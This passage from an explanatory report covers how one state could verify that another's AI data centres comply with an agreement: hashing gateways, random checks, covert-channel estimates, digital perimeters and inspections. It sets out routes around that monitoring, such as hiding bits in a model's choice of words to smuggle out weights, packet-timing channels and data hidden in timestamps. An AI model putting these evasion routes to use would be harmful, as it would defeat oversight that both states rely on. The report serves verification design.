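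Next, a chip that B trusts hashes the contents of the packets in groups, perhaps 100 at a time, and sends B only the hashes. A might suspect this chip of sending something else, so an optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives A a copy of everything B receives. A can calculate the hashes itself and check that they match. A also controls a device that sends the hashes on at fixed times, so that B's chip can't signal through its timing, and another splitter lets B confirm that A's device hasn't altered them. Both states still have to inspect the splitters, but this is much easier than inspecting a processor.

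B can challenge any hash later. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and the model sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If B challenges it, the provider has to retrieve its records of both exchanges and submit them to a separate facility. B trusts the facility to check the records, but B's staff can't read them there. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the hash that B already holds. It can also rerun the requests on the stated model. If the provider logged the invoices in place of the breaker, the hashes won't match, and if it logged neither, it will have no records to submit.

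### What random checks can find

B wouldn't challenge every hash. If a share *p* of the records is false and B checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a single check has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 3,200 checks all find nothing is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4 percent, so B has a 96 percent chance of catching the provider. The result doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

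This protects well against a secret programme that uses the data centre every day. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft by Cankaya, argues that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if B catches it even once.

As with re-execution, random checks are much worse at finding a single question. At 100 packets per hash, a fully busy data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would generate about 5.4 trillion hashes in March. The 800-word answer would account for about 11 of them. B would need roughly 1.6 trillion random checks to have a 96 percent chance of checking at least one of those 11.

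B would do better to choose hashes by time, since both states can note when each one arrives. If the investigators knew that the attacker had used the model between 02:16 and 02:17 on 14 March, they could challenge every hash from that minute. Rerunning everything from that minute would take up to about 1,700 chip-hours, or less than two hours for a facility with 1,000 chips.

The facility could also search all of March for the make of relay without rerunning anything. It would only have to check that the provider's stored text matched the hashes and then search it. By the highest estimate, March's output would fill about 107 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 to hash around 50 gigabytes a second, so ten of them could hash the month's output in under three days if the disks could read it that fast. Unlike a search of an ordinary log, this search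 would cover everything that left through the gateway, although it would miss a disguised question.

### Storage, cost and remaining leaks

The storage estimate is high because it assumes that the provider sends every token in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging. On that assumption, the provider would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, and B would receive up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the provider's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes backups, electricity and the building, but sending several tokens together and compressing the text could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

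Grouping tokens also protects A's secrets. If each hash covered a single token, B could identify the token by hashing all roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The authors therefore recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or hashing many packets together.

Some hidden channels would remain. The last column of the table shows how long an 800-word answer, about 38,000 bits, would take to leak through each.

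| Channel | Estimated capacity | Time for 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the model's choice of words | About 40 million bits a second, for 200,000 busy chips | A thousandth of a second |
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window on one link, before further measures | About 20 seconds |
| Faked breakdowns that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day | About a month |

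The order in which packets from different customers leave could carry even more information than the number of packets. The design would fix both the order and the number of packets per connection, which would close most of both channels.

The choice of words is the serious leak. Rerunning a request tolerates small rounding differences, which a cheat could use to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. At that rate, someone controlling every answer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The 800 words about the breaker would need around 400,000 tokens of innocent-looking text, which a large data centre produces almost instantly. Making reruns exact would shrink this channel, perhaps close to zero. The gateway also does nothing about incoming secret messages, so a photograph attached to a prompt could contain the question.

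Nobody had built the gateway when the design was published. Its designers had simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with fairly cheap parts. Most of the components exist. Researchers have cleaned headers at full speed with a programmable network switch, and the German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices to record its trading traffic. But Cankaya notes that nobody has yet made a header cleaner with its logic fixed in circuits, which a treaty would probably need. Cankaya also lists what enters and leaves an AI data centre as an open question. If much of the traffic has nothing to do with prompts and answers, A will find it harder to account for all of it.

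### Other ways to build a digital perimeter

The gateway is one version of what *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls a digital perimeter, a boundary that data can't cross without B noticing. The paper describes four ways to build one. The data centre can have no outside connection, with couriers carrying encrypted files in and out. Special equipment can fingerprint all traffic, as in the June design. The equipment can instead use keys from both A and B to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither can read it without the other. Or the data centre can combine fingerprinting with this double encryption.

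Only fingerprinting suits a company that sells access to a chatbot, because its customers need a network connection and couldn't read their answers if B held one of the keys. Double encryption would be more useful for finished models, because A couldn't use a new model outside the building until B agreed.

Harack and colleagues would also put smaller perimeters inside the large one, for example around each group of a few hundred chips. Someone sneaking data out would then have to defeat at least two sets of equipment. They caution that B could inspect everything crossing a perimeter and still not know what it meant, since someone can hide data in the last digits of a timestamp. AI agents make this worse because they constantly send out requests while browsing the web, and Harack and colleagues think the resulting problems may be impossible to solve.

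### Where taps fit among the six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, describes six mostly independent ways, or "layers", to check compliance with an AI agreement. The layers are intended for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. Much smaller uses are harder to check, as the last column shows.

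| Layer | How it works | Could it reveal a small forbidden use? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Possibly |
| Network taps | Devices record data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | Possibly |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Unlikely, because it would disappear in the margin of error |
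| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The taps that Baker and colleagues consider strongest would sit between individual AI chips and monitor the calculation itself. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to fit the taps. The June design avoids this redesign by monitoring only the edge of the data centre, so it can't directly detect a secret calculation whose result stays inside.

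A full system has to establish that the declared work is what the chips really did, that it was allowed, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. The system is only as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose whichever of the four B checks least well. The gateway helps B check declared work and detect undeclared work in known data centres. Software in the separate facility would have to judge whether a use was allowed, which would be hard because an honest engineer and a saboteur may type the same question.

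### Keeping prompts long enough to check them

None of this works unless the provider keeps the text that was hashed, and many providers now delete that text within weeks. An appendix to the RAND paper lists five ways to reduce the risk to privacy, but several of them would undermine B's search.

The agreement could exempt customers with little data, including the consultancy, on the grounds that a large violation would need too many of them to cooperate. It could shorten storage to perhaps a few days. That is long enough if B makes its random checks promptly, but not if B asks in September about a request made in March. The provider could also keep only a small sample, which B would choose from the hashes without seeing the text. A sample would again support a yearly assurance much better than a search for one request.

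Large customers could store their own prompts and produce them when asked. A guilty customer might claim to have lost the file, but B would know it was missing because B would hold its hash. The last option is to encrypt the data and keep it in a secure building in the customer's own country. Combining these two options, with storage for a year or more, looks best for B's purposes. The obstacle is privacy rather than cost, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model.

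### Uses that never cross the tap

The gateway would block one of the easier ways to evade an ordinary log, which is a contract that forbids the provider from storing text. If A's intelligence service had such a contract, its traffic would still pass through the gateway and leave hashes. The provider would have to break either the contract or the agreement, so the service would have good reason to go elsewhere.

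| Where the model runs | Would a tap at declared data centres reveal it? | Would an inspector? | Would a whistleblower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hidden data centre | No | Yes, with a lead to the site | Quite possibly |
| A few hidden servers | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A classified government system | Only if the agreement covers it | Only if A lets the inspector in | Possibly, at great personal risk |
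| A customer's own machines | No | Only if the agreement covers the customer | Possibly |
| Anyone's machine, from downloaded weights | No | No | Only by luck |

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs chips, builders and a great deal of electricity. Satellite images and power-grid records could lead inspectors to it. A could put the building underground or under water, but Baker and colleagues observe that few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and their employees could reveal the project. B could also track AI chips from the factory to their destruction and check a random sample along the way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching devices to chips, which would help B track them because the devices could confirm that everything an operator had bought for a data centre was still connected there.

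The chips that A already owns are a weak point, because nobody has tracked them from the start. A few servers are enough to run many models, and they can sit in an ordinary office. The device proposal would exempt small, poorly connected groups of chips from detailed checks on how they were used. That is sensible if the worry is somebody training a huge model, but a model running on one such group could easily answer the question about the breaker.

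**Classified government systems.** In principle, a tap could work here as it does elsewhere, since B would receive only hashes. But A would have to admit that the site existed and let foreign inspectors examine it. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors could check one and fit it with monitoring equipment, and A's armed forces could then move it to a secret location. The equipment would need careful design, because a sensor that recorded the exact time of a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse could help B work out where the container was.

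If the agreement exempts classified systems, B has to rely on spies or a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, and building a model secretly with that many people would risk a leak. But using a finished model takes only a handful of people with security clearances. They also wouldn't need to send anything past a tap, because the answer in the sample record names just two commands, which an officer could read on a screen inside the building and remember.

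**Models on customers' machines.** Some organisations run a provider's model on their own servers to keep their data private. The provider's contracts would show B which customers have a copy, but not what they ask it. Extending taps to every hospital and bank with a few AI chips would be very intrusive, which is one reason the RAND paper leaves small-scale computing mostly out of its scope. An employee might report a colleague's misuse, or B might ask for the organisation's own log, but that log would raise the same doubts as a provider's.

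If a customer instead rents chips in a large data centre and runs its own model there, the company that owns the building may keep no usage log, but a tap would capture the traffic. If the customer encrypts everything, the agreement would have to require the customer to keep the keys.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them to any country and run them without a provider, so there is no account to search or cable to tap. Investigators might find the prompts on a suspect's computer after an arrest, and intelligence services might overhear something, but none of the six layers would reliably reveal the use. Nor would they reliably reveal the use of a private copy that A's government made before the taps were installed. An agreement could still cover the newest models, as long as their developers haven't released the weights. Baker and colleagues see this as the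 realistic purpose of verification, because it would give states time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability spreads.

### Inspectors, spies and consent

The gateway also works only if data has no other way out of the building. Servers can leak data through radio waves, heat or the power supply, and an employee can carry out a disk. Cankaya's working draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, where the cables run and whether the machines emit suspicious signals. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the equipment.

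A company could reasonably find this intolerable. Harack and colleagues reply that the heaviest inspections would come at the beginning. Afterwards, inspectors would return when the operator changed its equipment, when B demanded a visit, or at random. Between visits, cameras and sensors would detect tampering with the hardware without revealing what the chips were calculating. Scher and Thiergart think the two sides could jointly monitor the entrances within two years, largely with the fences and cameras that data centres already have. They cite START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which provided for similar monitoring at some missile plants. They expect that inspectors would want to install their own cameras inside the data centre.

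A's security services would object that B was asking to put its own electronics in one of the most sensitive buildings in the country. The splitters would partly address this, since A would see every signal that B's chip sent out. Baker and colleagues also propose that both states examine and use the same simple design, and that A be allowed to take apart a random sample of the devices. A's staff could accompany the inspectors at all times, as hosts have done in nuclear arms control. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data that a chip is processing, so B should get only totals from the sensors.

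Secrets could also escape from the separate facility, because it handles readable prompts. Cankaya would build it inside A's data centre, with no outside connection except a few controlled links. Three small groups of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, would each run the same check, and a result could leave only if all three matched. A computer rigged to leak secrets could still cause a mismatch, and each mismatch would give its owner one bit of information, so the two states would have to limit how many they tolerated.

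These safeguards seem fairly convincing for data that travels by cable, but they do less to limit what inspectors notice in person. Over years of visits, they will learn how many chips A has, how often the chips break and when the building is busy, and A may think this alone gives B too much of an advantage.

B would also need to avoid treating every mismatch as an attack, because a faulty chip or a bug can change a hash. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The system would need long testing to establish what ordinary errors look like. Baker and colleagues suggest that B respond to a mismatch by first asking for an explanation, then inspecting the suspicious machines more closely, and demanding a temporary shutdown only in an extreme case.

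The equipment can't be installed without A's consent, which A could later withdraw. If A cut the cable to the gateway, the hashes would stop, and B would notice at once but wouldn't know why. The RAND paper points out that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so B wouldn't have to prove what A had done inside the data centre.
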